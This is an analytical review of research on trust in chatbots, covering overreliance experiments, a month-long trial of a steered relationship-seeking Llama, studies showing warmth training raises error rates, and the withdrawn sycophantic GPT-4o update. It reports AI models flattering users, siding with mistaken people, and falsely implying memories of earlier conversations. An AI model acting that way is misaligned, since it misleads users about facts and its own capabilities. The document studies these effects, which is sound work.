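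When the researchers asked participants how they had decided what to believe, only seven mentioned the chatbot's warmth. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four against, including one who found the chatbot often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The researchers infer that warmth influences people without their noticing, but participants may also have rarely mentioned it because it hardly affected them.

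One data-cleaning step could have hidden some overreliance. The researchers removed anyone who both agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished the survey in under five minutes. They meant to exclude people who were not trying, but a person who trusts a chatbot completely would behave in much the same way.

### Trust measured after the mistakes

People who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right (coefficient 0.54) and worse when it was wrong (-0.37). Across all the questions, the two effects cancelled out, as they would if these people simply accepted more of its answers.

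The researchers attribute this to trust that people brought with them. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire at the end, as in the flood experiment, and by then the chatbot had given them three wrong answers. The questions were about whether AI chatbots in general are reliable and dependable, have integrity and deserve trust. Participants who had looked up the answers and caught several mistakes had good reason to give low scores, while those who had accepted everything might never have learned of the mistakes. The researchers quote one participant as an example of default distrust, but this person complained that the chatbots "were mostly wrong", which sounds more like a judgment based on the task.

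*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a study of tools that help people check AI answers, found a similar link between accepting answers and trusting the AI. It suggests that people who accept more answers conclude that the AI must be accurate, and then trust it more. The same could have happened here.

Some of the trust must have existed beforehand, since people who used chatbots more often also trusted them more (a correlation of 0.33). Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, also found that people with higher trust in AI deferred more to an AI assistant that was sometimes faulty. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, the 359 participants in one of their experiments followed the assistant's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. The second figure covers only occasions when people had used the assistant.

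Frequent use may bring some protection against wrong answers as well as more trust. In *The Decision to Verify*, frequent users were also more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "large language model" (a correlation of 0.41). When the chatbot was wrong, a one-standard-deviation increase in this familiarity multiplied the odds of finding the right answer by 1.5, while an equal increase in trust reduced them by about the same factor. Familiarity didn't make people more likely to check the chatbot's answers, so it may have helped them judge what they found.

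An earlier survey describes in more detail the people who trust chatbots most. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) asked 173 people in the United States about searching for information with ChatGPT and Google. Of these, 113 used both every day, and 60 used Google daily but ChatGPT less often. The table shows how strongly each group agreed with four statements, on a scale from 1 to 5.

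| Statement | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has human-like qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is easier, even if it is sometimes wrong | 3.54 | 2.38 |
| I would prefer ChatGPT because it is human-like, even if it is sometimes wrong | 3.52 | 2.72 |

Yazan and colleagues infer from the last two rows that many people would give up some accuracy for convenience or a more personal experience. But nobody in the survey had to make that trade, and the statements did not specify how often ChatGPT would be wrong or whether Google would be more accurate. People who use both tools may also tolerate ChatGPT's errors because they expect to catch them with Google. The researchers raise this possibility but did not ask participants whether they checked ChatGPT's answers.

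Trust and perceived human-likeness often went together. Among the daily users of both tools, 70% rated ChatGPT highly on each. The survey cannot show which leads to the other.

The survey's claim about age is weaker. Yazan and colleagues conclude that middle-aged adults use ChatGPT less than younger people do but trust it more, which could leave them open to misinformation. Only people aged 30 to 40 fit this description (average trust score 4.26). Those aged 40 to 55 had the lowest score of any age group (3.79), and people over 55, who used ChatGPT least, had the second highest (4.15).

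### When doubt helps and when it doesn't

The strongest predictor of rejecting the chatbot's answer was thinking that the question was too hard for it. An increase of one standard deviation in perceived difficulty cut the odds of accepting a right answer to about a fifth, and the odds of accepting a wrong answer to less than a sixth. People who doubted the chatbot therefore rejected right answers almost as readily as wrong ones.

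This doubt slightly lowered their scores overall (odds ratio 0.84, p = .029). Like the wary user B in the earlier example, they lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by rejecting wrong ones. The researchers call this underreliance and say that participants underestimated the chatbot.

That judgement seems harsh, because the researchers chose the questions to mislead chatbots. They had planned to use questions from a public collection that two chatbots had both answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them. So they kept one and wrote five more that exploited the same weakness, with sources that conflict or match only part of the question. Participants who suspected that these questions were hard for a chatbot were right, but they couldn't tell which of its answers to reject.

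Participants also rated each question's difficulty after choosing their own answer. Someone who found a website that contradicted the chatbot might only then have decided that the question was too hard for it. In that case, the disagreement would have influenced the rating.

The number of ordinary websites participants visited had no detectable link with their accuracy. The researchers suggest that people fixed on the chatbot's answer because they saw it first, and then settled for any page that agreed with it.

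A simpler explanation is that the researchers chose the most common misleading answer in the search results for each question, so anyone who searched was likely to find pages that supported the chatbot's mistake. One question asked which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries favoured the chatbot's wrong answer, Venezuela, over Colombia. Another question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The answer depended on whether an Estonian law of 2000 counted, or only a French decision of 2009.

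Someone who read two or three such pages before agreeing with the chatbot overrelied on it by the usual definition, but not out of blind trust. The result may not apply to questions that one official page would settle, such as the notice period in a rental contract.

The researchers also recommend asking a second AI system, because participants who tended to consult other AI tools scored higher. But individual participants did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual. This suggests that people who use several AI tools are better at such tasks for some other reason. The link between using other AI tools and accuracy was also clear only when the original chatbot was right. When it was wrong, opening more AI pages had no detectable effect on accuracy.

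### Who checks what a chatbot tells them

Browser logs showed that 82 of the 199 participants visited at least one non-AI website for every question, 63 never visited one, and the other 54 did so for only some questions. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, and its warmth made no detectable difference. The researchers conclude that checking is a personal habit that has little to do with the answer.

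They also treat checking every answer as a sign of underreliance. But checking an answer is different from rejecting it, and checking was sensible with a chatbot that was wrong half the time.

The task may also have made people look more set in their habits than they are. All six questions were obscure and carried the same small payment, and participants rated their familiarity with the topics at about 2 out of 7. Someone who checks only unfamiliar subjects would have checked all six. When participants described their approach, 115 said they check under certain conditions.

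In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 adults in the United States who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 people said they never check its answers and 14 said they always do, while almost everyone else said they check some of the time. The main reason people gave for checking was to be sure of the facts for themselves, and 39% said they check when the subject is important.

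Other surveys report even more checking. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what they are told and 51% said they verify selectively. In *Alignment Debt* (2025), 85% said they cross-check AI output against other sources. The figure was 92% among those who had run into reliability problems and 81% among the rest, so experiencing errors may make people more careful.

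Browsing records show that people rarely click on the sources cited in AI search summaries. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Pew Research Center, 2025) analysed a month of browsing by 900 adults in the United States. When a Google search page included an AI summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary.

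Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) analysed 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found users visibly checking facts in 8.7% of them. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of each chatbot's references.

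Part of the gap comes from counting different things. A person who checks one answer in twenty can truthfully say she sometimes checks, but a log of her conversations would show almost no checking. People may also exaggerate a habit that sounds responsible.

But logs of clicks and conversations are also incomplete. Anthropic could not see whether users looked something up in another window. In *The Decision to Verify*, about two thirds of participants visited at least one ordinary website, but links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of those visits. People who want to check an answer apparently prefer to run their own search, so few clicks on a chatbot's sources does not prove that they believed it without checking. The experiment probably also encouraged checking, because every page had a search button and participants had installed a tracker themselves.

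### Does trust stop people from checking?

In the browser logs, higher trust was strongly linked with less checking. When trust was one standard deviation higher, the odds that a given person would visit an ordinary website were about one-fifteenth as high (coefficient -2.72). More trusting people were also less likely to consult another AI tool, but more likely to ask further questions of the chatbot whose answer was in doubt.

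In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) disputes the assumption that people check a chatbot's answers less as they trust it more. He asked 153 people, most of them students who used chatbots daily, how far they agreed that they generally trust a chatbot's answers and that they double-check its information before acting on it. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.01, or practically zero.

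Pyae argues that checking has become routine for these users, as a careful writer proofreads a text without expecting it to be bad. One respondent reported usually trusting the chatbot when it had all the necessary data, and added, "i always check the response." If Pyae is right, designers who want people to check responses should make checking quicker and easier, and need not make people more suspicious.

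The evidence that trust and checking are unrelated is weaker than it first appears. The survey measured each attitude with a single question, which makes real relationships harder to detect. Excluding five people who gave the same response to all ten rating questions moved the correlation to -0.12, with a plausible range from -0.28 to 0.04. A modest tendency for trusting people to check less would fit these figures. The survey also relied on self-reported checking, and most respondents were young and studied technical subjects.

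Even so, the two studies' results conflict. The result from the browser logs roughly converts to a correlation of about -0.4, well outside the range Pyae found.

The timing of the trust questionnaire could explain much of the difference. In the experiment, people who checked could discover that the chatbot was often wrong and then give it a low trust score. In everyday use, people who check will often find that the answer was right, so they have no reason to trust the chatbot less. Checking would then be linked to low trust in the experiment but not in everyday use, even if trust had little influence on who checks. Neither study can test this, because each measured trust only once. A better experiment would measure trust before the first question and again after the last.

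## A month of conversations with a chatbot built to befriend its users

Feelings about a chatbot can change as people get used to it, which an hour-long experiment will miss. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, paid British adults to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. Some got a version that tried to build a relationship with them, while others got one that avoided doing so. The friendly versions made people feel better understood and gave some the false impression that the chatbot remembered them, but people did not find these versions more helpful.

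### Turning friendliness up and down

Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's manner with a steering vector. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which it updates over many layers. Some directions in this internal activity correspond to traits in the model's replies. A steering vector is one such direction, written as a list of numbers that researchers add to the model's activity, or subtract from it, while the model runs:

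steered activity = normal activity + λ × steering vector

The researchers scale the vector by a multiplier, λ (lambda). At 0 the model behaves as usual, at +1 they add the whole vector, and at −1 they subtract it.

To find the right direction, they used AI models to generate about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. The relationship-seeking replies joked, expressed feelings, claimed life experiences or showed a personal interest in the user. A training procedure then adjusted the vector so that adding it raised the following quantity and subtracting it lowered it:

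(change in log-probability of the friendly reply) − (change in log-probability of the distant reply)

The log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model produces a given reply. The model itself, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, stayed the same throughout.

A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, although this test used stronger steering (λ = ±1.5) than the main trial.

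At the strengths used in the trial, the vector changed the model's scores on most of 12 standard ability tests by no more than 5%. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the replies steadily friendlier as λ rose, and no less coherent. But the model's average score on a sycophancy test also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The friendly versions were therefore probably also more agreeable, and people may have been responding partly to that.

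The main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five settings (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). Half discussed emotional topics such as health and relationships, and half debated UK policy. Half also had a chatbot with a memory, in the form of summaries of their earlier chats, while the rest started afresh each time. Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes, and 1,820 people reached the last one. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions about a month later.

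### Feeling understood without getting more help

The table shows differences in average ratings on scales from 0 to 100. In the middle column, a positive number means the two relationship-seeking settings scored higher than the two relationship-avoiding ones. In the last column, a positive number means emotional topics scored higher than political ones.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking vs relationship-avoiding | Emotional vs political topics |
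|---|---|---|
| Helpful | no detectable difference (+0.2) | −4.3 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Engaging | +7.4 | no detectable difference (+0.6) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Self-reported reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +5.4 |

The friendly versions had their largest effect on whether people saw the chatbot as a friend, though on average people still saw it more as a tool. They had no detectable effect on how helpful people found it. The plausible range for the difference is −1.9 to +2.3 points, which rules out all but a small gain. Kim and colleagues had suggested something similar about teenagers, based on much weaker evidence.

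This result counts against the idea that feeling close to a chatbot is enough to make people think it is competent. However, helpfulness is only a rough stand-in for competence trust, because two people can find a chatbot equally helpful while one believes far more of what it tells her.

Kadambi and colleagues did find that warmth made a chatbot seem more useful, by the equivalent of about 9 points out of 100. But their participants could compare several versions, whereas each person in the month-long trial used only one.

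Some of the gaps in the table may exist because the cold versions put people off. The middle column leaves out the unsteered model because users could more easily change its manner by asking. A 10-point gap in feeling understood could therefore mean that friendly replies raised the score 10 points above an ordinary chatbot's, or that most of the gap came from distant replies lowering it.

Among people who already use AI for company, closeness and usefulness do tend to go together. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, two researchers sorted 467 such users into five groups, from those who treated the AI as an object to those who felt an intimate bond with it. Practical motives and companionship rose together across the groups. This fits with the trial if people grow close to a chatbot after it has been useful to them. In that case, making a chatbot friendlier would not make it more useful. But the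 researchers surveyed users only once, so the results cannot show whether closeness or usefulness came first. People who are keen on AI may also rate both highly.

### Seeming to remember

Each week, participants answered "Did the AI seem to remember your previous conversations?" on a scale from "Not at all" (0) to "Definitely" (100). In half of the trial, the chatbot had no memory, so the correct answer was "Not at all". Among these participants, people with a relationship-seeking version gave ratings 13.2 points higher than people with a relationship-avoiding one.

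The chatbot's friendly manner led people to overestimate its memory, which is the trial's clearest evidence of people misjudging what a system can do. Someone who wrongly thinks an assistant remembers her penicillin allergy might not mention it again when she asks about an antibiotic.

Still, most people were not badly fooled. The average rating was 33 among people whose chatbot had no memory, compared with 84 among those whose chatbot had one. A 13-point gap around that average of 33 suggests ratings of very roughly 26 for the distant versions and 40 for the friendly ones, both correctly below the midpoint. Friendliness raised ratings about a quarter as much as an actual memory did.

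This could have happened in at least two ways. People may have inferred that the chatbot remembered them, since someone who talks to you like a friend usually does. Or the chatbot may have told them it did. The vector encouraged claims of lived experience, and a model that makes up a childhood could also make up memories of past conversations. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they call for different remedies. A developer could train a model not to make false claims about its memory, but that would not stop users from inferring a memory from its tone.

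Giving the chatbot a real memory made people see it as slightly more of a friend (+3.0) but had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it. Akbulut and colleagues likewise found that repeated exposure to a model mattered more than giving it personal information.

After a month, talking to a friendly version had also made people more likely to say that AI assistants in general seem conscious (+11.0). They also gave ratings 4.9 points higher to statements that AI really is conscious, self-aware or able to feel. Most participants still thought it was not.

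Whether an AI system could be conscious is disputed, so this belief can't be checked against a known answer the way beliefs about memory can. But everyone in the trial talked to the same underlying model, and a friendlier manner gave them little reason to reach a different view of what AI is.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, users could feel deep companionship with the AI without thinking that it could feel anything. A notice that a chatbot has no feelings might therefore correct a false belief without making users feel less close to it.

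### What "reliance" meant

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking people how far they agreed with two statements: that they wished they could bring their problems or decisions to the AI outside the daily chats, and that they had used information from the AI or acted on its advice that week. Only the second statement describes behaviour, and participants reported that behaviour themselves.

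The friendly versions raised this score by 2.7 points, which was only just significant (p = .042 after correction for multiple tests). Talking about emotional topics raised it by 8.6 points, and this effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. In this trial, the topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's friendliness did. Emotional conversations increased reliance even though people rated them as less helpful than the political ones.

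The wording of the statements probably explains part of this gap. Someone who tells a chatbot about an argument with her sister may get advice she can follow that week, while someone who debates national policy with it has little to act on and fewer problems or decisions to bring back to it.

More importantly, the trial cannot measure overreliance or underreliance, because nobody checked whether the chatbot's advice was right. People who relied on it more may have been making good use of good advice, or following a model that told them what they wanted to hear. The trial did include tasks closer to real decisions, such as discussing with the chatbot whether to give part of a £5 bonus to charity, but Kirk and colleagues left those results for a separate paper.

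### More friendliness, and more weeks

Engagement, attachment and seeing the chatbot as a friend all peaked at the moderate friendliness setting (λ = 0.5) rather than the maximum. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Kadambi and colleagues similarly found that trust stopped rising at medium warmth. But the month-long trial tested only one setting between normal and maximal friendliness, so the true peak could be above or below 0.5.

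Kirk and colleagues compared commercial products with the steered Llama by collecting replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and having GPT-4.1 score them for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. The typical score rose by nearly one point a year. The median model from 2025 matched Llama at a steering strength of about 0.28, a little over halfway from no steering to the setting that people responded to most.

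That comparison uses single replies to 100 test messages, and a product may behave differently over a month. The researchers also estimated that the trial's model was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading systems of the time. A more capable chatbot might be friendly in subtler ways that people would not tire of. It might also be useful enough that its manner would matter less.

In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the distant ones. A company that picks a model by asking people which of two replies they like better would see something closer to the 11-point gap, and could end up training for a quality that regular users value much less than new users do.

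By contrast, people's sadness that their conversations had finished, which Kirk and colleagues asked about each week, rose in all groups. It rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and somewhat faster with friendlier versions. Over the same period, people felt less and less understood. The researchers describe this as people "wanting" the chatbot more while "liking" it less.

However, most of the rise came in the final week, when "finished this week" in the statement meant that the conversations were over for good, rather than just until Monday. A job that paid £12 an hour was also ending, so some of the sadness may have been about the end of the study.

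What people already think of chatbots also affects how they come to see a new one. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants saw it differently from their own companion at first, but their ratings of the two began to converge from the third week, even though the new chatbot was not specially designed for companionship. Their opinion of their own companion strongly predicted their opinion of the new one.

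Part of a "relationship" with a chatbot may therefore be an expectation that the user brings to it. People may also get into the habit of answering the same questionnaire the same way, which would look much the same in the data. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, random assignment spread such expectations roughly evenly across the five settings, so they cannot explain the differences between settings.

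### Whether these bonds are attachment

Psychologists disagree about what to call such bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They conclude that people can form meaningful connections with these systems, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct addiction.

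In classic attachment theory, a child attached to a parent, or one partner to another, wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when they are apart. Liking someone's company is not enough to count as attachment. Addiction has its own criteria, such as losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite harm.

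By that standard, the month-long trial does not establish attachment either. Kirk and colleagues' main measure of attachment was sadness at the end of the week's conversations, which is a mild form of separation distress. Wanting to talk to the AI about problems is close to turning to it in distress. None of their main measures shows that the chatbot served as a secure base.

Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment by what people did. At the end of the study, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could say goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay, or leave at once. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% said goodbye. The odds were about half as high among those who had a single conversation, or roughly 28% of people. But participants were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the difference may not be due to the extra weeks.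 The overall goodbye rate did not differ detectably between the friendly and distant versions of the chatbot, which were randomly assigned.

The evidence for addiction is weaker still. Kirk and colleagues put 23% of participants in a "dependency" profile and estimate that relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people who used them. But participants fit this profile in the main classification if their liking for the chatbot fell over the month while their sadness at parting rose, however small the changes. The trial also paid people to hold one short conversation a day, so it could not show them losing control of the habit. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health. Kirk and colleagues think the problem may be more accurately described as chatbots taking time away from better activities than as addiction.

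Others use stronger language. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a 2025 talk, Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute describes "addiction-like patterns" in which people seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. The theory paper *Human-AI attachment* (2026) treats attachment to AI as a real but one-way bond. *Self-Expansion Through AI* cites research in which users sought to stay close to an AI and turned to it for comfort, two of the four functions of attachment. Users have also reportedly been distressed after losing access to a companion, and Boles (2026) writes in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some grieved after an update to its personality.

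Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales of "AI dependence" based on symptoms such as craving and withdrawal may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from functional dependence. A single question about withdrawal would give the same score to a programmer who feels uneasy when her coding assistant goes down because she has a deadline and to someone who feels just as uneasy when a companion chatbot goes down because he misses its company.

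According to Dolan, the 12 studies in the review by Impram and colleagues are not a complete set, and the records of the original literature search did not survive. Some people could be attached or addicted to chatbots even though the 12 studies did not prove it, and a trial of the general public could easily miss a small number of such people.

The dispute over the word "attachment" matters a good deal for doctors deciding whom to treat, but less for judging trust. The finding that friendly versions made people feel better understood and overestimate the chatbot's memory rests on random assignment and does not depend on that word. These effects appeared in ordinary adults who mostly still thought of the chatbot as a tool, so users can misjudge what a chatbot can do without forming a deep bond with it.

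## Language models trained to be warmer and what happened to their accuracy

Making a chatbot friendlier can change how often it is right, as well as what people think of it. The month-long trial hinted at this, since the steering vector that made the model friendlier also made it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested the idea directly in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They trained five language models to reply more warmly, then asked the original and warm versions the same questions. The warm versions made more mistakes. *Nature* published the final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), which added a further control.

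### Rewriting the tone and keeping the facts

The researchers began with 1,617 conversations that users had donated. These included factual questions, coding, creative writing and requests for advice, so that the models would not learn to be warm in only one kind of task. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 of the chatbot's replies as if the user's "closest and most supportive friend" had written them.

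The instructions told GPT-4o to "preserve all factual details, technical accuracy, and core content without change". It was to add warmth by offering "sincere reassurance and encouragement" and by acknowledging and validating the user's feelings. It was to add closeness by writing informally and using an inclusive "we". The instructions ruled out emojis and most greetings, so the warmth was subtler than that of the search assistant that opened every reply with "Amazing question!"

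The researchers then fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's Llama (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o, which means they trained these existing models further on the rewritten replies. They measured warmth with GPT-2, a small older model, by calculating how much more likely a reply was to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer.

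The test questions had known answers. The researchers took 500 questions each from collections of trivia, common misconceptions and medical exam problems, plus 125 about conspiracy theories and other false claims. They reworded the medical problems as if a worried relative were asking, so "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". GPT-4o marked the answers, and its marks matched those of two human markers on 90% and 86% of a sample.

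### How many more mistakes

On average, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points. The rise was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. One warm model's answer to a question about whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina included an invitation to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and the statement that many people believe he escaped.

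The researchers also added personal remarks to the same questions. In some, the user expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), in others the user said they had told friends a wrong answer, and some included both. The table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to each model's error rate, based on the accuracy figures in the preprint.

| Model | Original error rate, plain question | Plain question | Sad user | User with a false belief | Sad user with a false belief |
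|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small | 17.0% | +15.1 | +9.2 | +13.4 | +13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 17.3% | +9.7 | +20.8 | +13.2 | +27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 21.5% | +4.8 | +11.5 | +4.5 | +10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | +4.1 | +2.3 | +6.8 | +6.9 |
| Llama-8B | 29.3% | +0.2 | +13.0 | +5.2 | +15.1 |

The warm version of the small Llama did almost as well as the original on plain questions, but when users added that they were sad, its error rate was 13 percentage points higher. A developer who tested only plain questions would have missed this.

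When users expressed sadness, the average gap between the warm and original versions of the five models widened from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Only three of the models drove this increase. For Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, the gap was smaller with a sad user than on plain questions. Ibrahim and colleagues nevertheless treat the increase as a general danger for vulnerable users. Anger and happiness did not reliably change the average gap, and admiration for the model narrowed it to 5.2 points.

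When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap was already 7.6 points when users stated no belief, so sycophancy does not explain all of it. The remaining 3.4 points depend on the user being wrong.

In the university's press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote that warmer chatbots were "up to 30% less accurate". That figure is close to the worst case in the table, in which the warm Qwen answered a sad user who was also mistaken, and is about four times the average rise in errors on plain questions.

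### Whether warmth was the cause

Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers looked for explanations other than warmth. On standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, four of the five warm models scored within three points of the originals. The fifth, the small Llama, fell from 64% to 55% on general knowledge. Warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates.

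For the best control, the researchers had the same replies rewritten to be brief, direct and unemotional, then fine-tuned Qwen, the large Llama and GPT-4o on them. The error rates of these cold models ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The large Llama's error rate on plain questions fell from 22% to 15%. Further training on these conversations therefore doesn't harm accuracy in itself. The warm models' replies were somewhat shorter, but this doesn't explain their rise in errors, which was still 7 points after adjusting for length.

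Some doubts remain about what the models learned. The instructions asked for validation as well as kindness, and a model trained to validate feelings might start to validate claims too. Training for warmth without validation might do less harm. The researchers also compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. If GPT-4o had introduced factual errors into some of the others, the models would have learned from them.

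Refusals may account for part of the rise in errors in the two Llama models. The originals declined 633 and 708 of 14,000 medical prompts, while the warm versions declined about 50 each. The researchers left refusals out of the medical scores, so the warm versions may have incorrectly answered hard questions that the originals had declined.

One sample reply gave a false impression of memory, similar to those in the month-long trial. When asked which Scottish politician had resigned in July 2000, the warm Mistral-Small apologised for "the mix-up earlier" and gave the wrong name. There had been no earlier mix-up, because each test consisted of a single message.

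### When trust rises and accuracy falls

If warmth makes people trust a model more while making it less accurate, both effects widen the gap between trust and capability. The numbers below are invented to show how the two effects combine.

| Out of 100 questions | Original model | Warmer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 80 | 73 |
| Answers users believe are right | 80 | 84 |
| Gap between belief and fact | 0 | 11 |
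| Share of wrong answers users accept | 50% | 60% |
| Wrong answers users accept | 10 | 16 |

Finding the 11-point gap between trust and accuracy would require both testing the model and surveying its users. The test would show only the 7-point fall in accuracy, and the survey only the 4-point rise in trust. Overreliance would rise from 50% to 60%, but that figure doesn't include the increase in wrong answers users face, from 20 to 27.

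Ibrahim and colleagues measured something close to the accuracy part of this example. The trust part is a guess, because they tested the models but didn't measure how much people relied on them. Users who caught the extra mistakes might trust the warm model less, and they are more likely to catch a mistake in a recipe that fails than in a medical answer they can't check.

### People trust a chatbot that takes their side

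Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that people give higher ratings to models that agree too readily. This makes the models more harmful than they would be if people marked them down.

The researchers first measured how often 11 models side with the user. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged each writer to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. In an example that The Decoder quotes, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

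In the main experiment of a preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with one of two chatbots for eight rounds. Both chatbots were GPT-4o, but one had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable, unjustified and unacceptable.

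People who talked to the agreeing chatbot felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the quality of its replies 9% higher and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Agreement raised trust in the chatbot's performance (competence trust) by 0.43 points on a scale from 0 to 7, and trust in its morals (alignment trust) by 0.45.

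The extra trust was unwarranted regardless of who was right in these conflicts. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so whether a chatbot agreed with a user did not depend on how the user had behaved. Yet participants described the agreeing chatbot as objective or fair about as often as the disagreeing one.

The size of the effect is less certain, because the study compared the flattering chatbot with one that condemned the user. Some of the gap in trust may come from people disliking the critical chatbot rather than from flattery raising their trust. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as agreement.

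In a separate experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a single reply. The reply either took their side or didn't, and was written in the tone of either a machine or a close friend. Taking their side raised their sense of being right by about two points, while the friendly tone had no detectable effect on it. Tone also had little effect on trust. The warm models' training made them agree with mistaken users more often, and this agreement could gain them trust even from people who are indifferent to a friendly manner.

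### Choosing an adviser who disagrees

People do not always choose the adviser that agrees with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values and then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma, and participants chose which one they would rather ask about a similar decision.

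For someone who valued friendship over achievement, one chatbot recommended going to the party for the friend's sake. A second recommended going because attending would help the person's reputation. A third recommended staying home, on the grounds that caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. People most often selected the third kind of adviser, which argued from their own values for the opposite choice. It received 40% of selections, compared with 31% for the adviser that matched both their values and their choice and 29% for the one that matched only their choice.

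Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative view if it starts from what they care about. But two of the three chatbots always recommended the option that fitted the person's values, and together they received 60% of selections. Selections from people who wanted that option were therefore divided between two chatbots. The researchers also inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire without asking participants what they would do, so some people who chose the "opposite" advice may have agreed with it.

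When participants considered the same chatbots for new tasks, such as drafting a message, their preference shifted by 13 points from the adviser that matched only their values towards the one that also matched their choice. For these tasks, they could no longer read the advice in advance. The dilemmas also belonged to other people, and someone can enjoy a good counterargument about a stranger's dilemma while still preferring agreement about her own.

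### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was meant to make its personality more intuitive and effective. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

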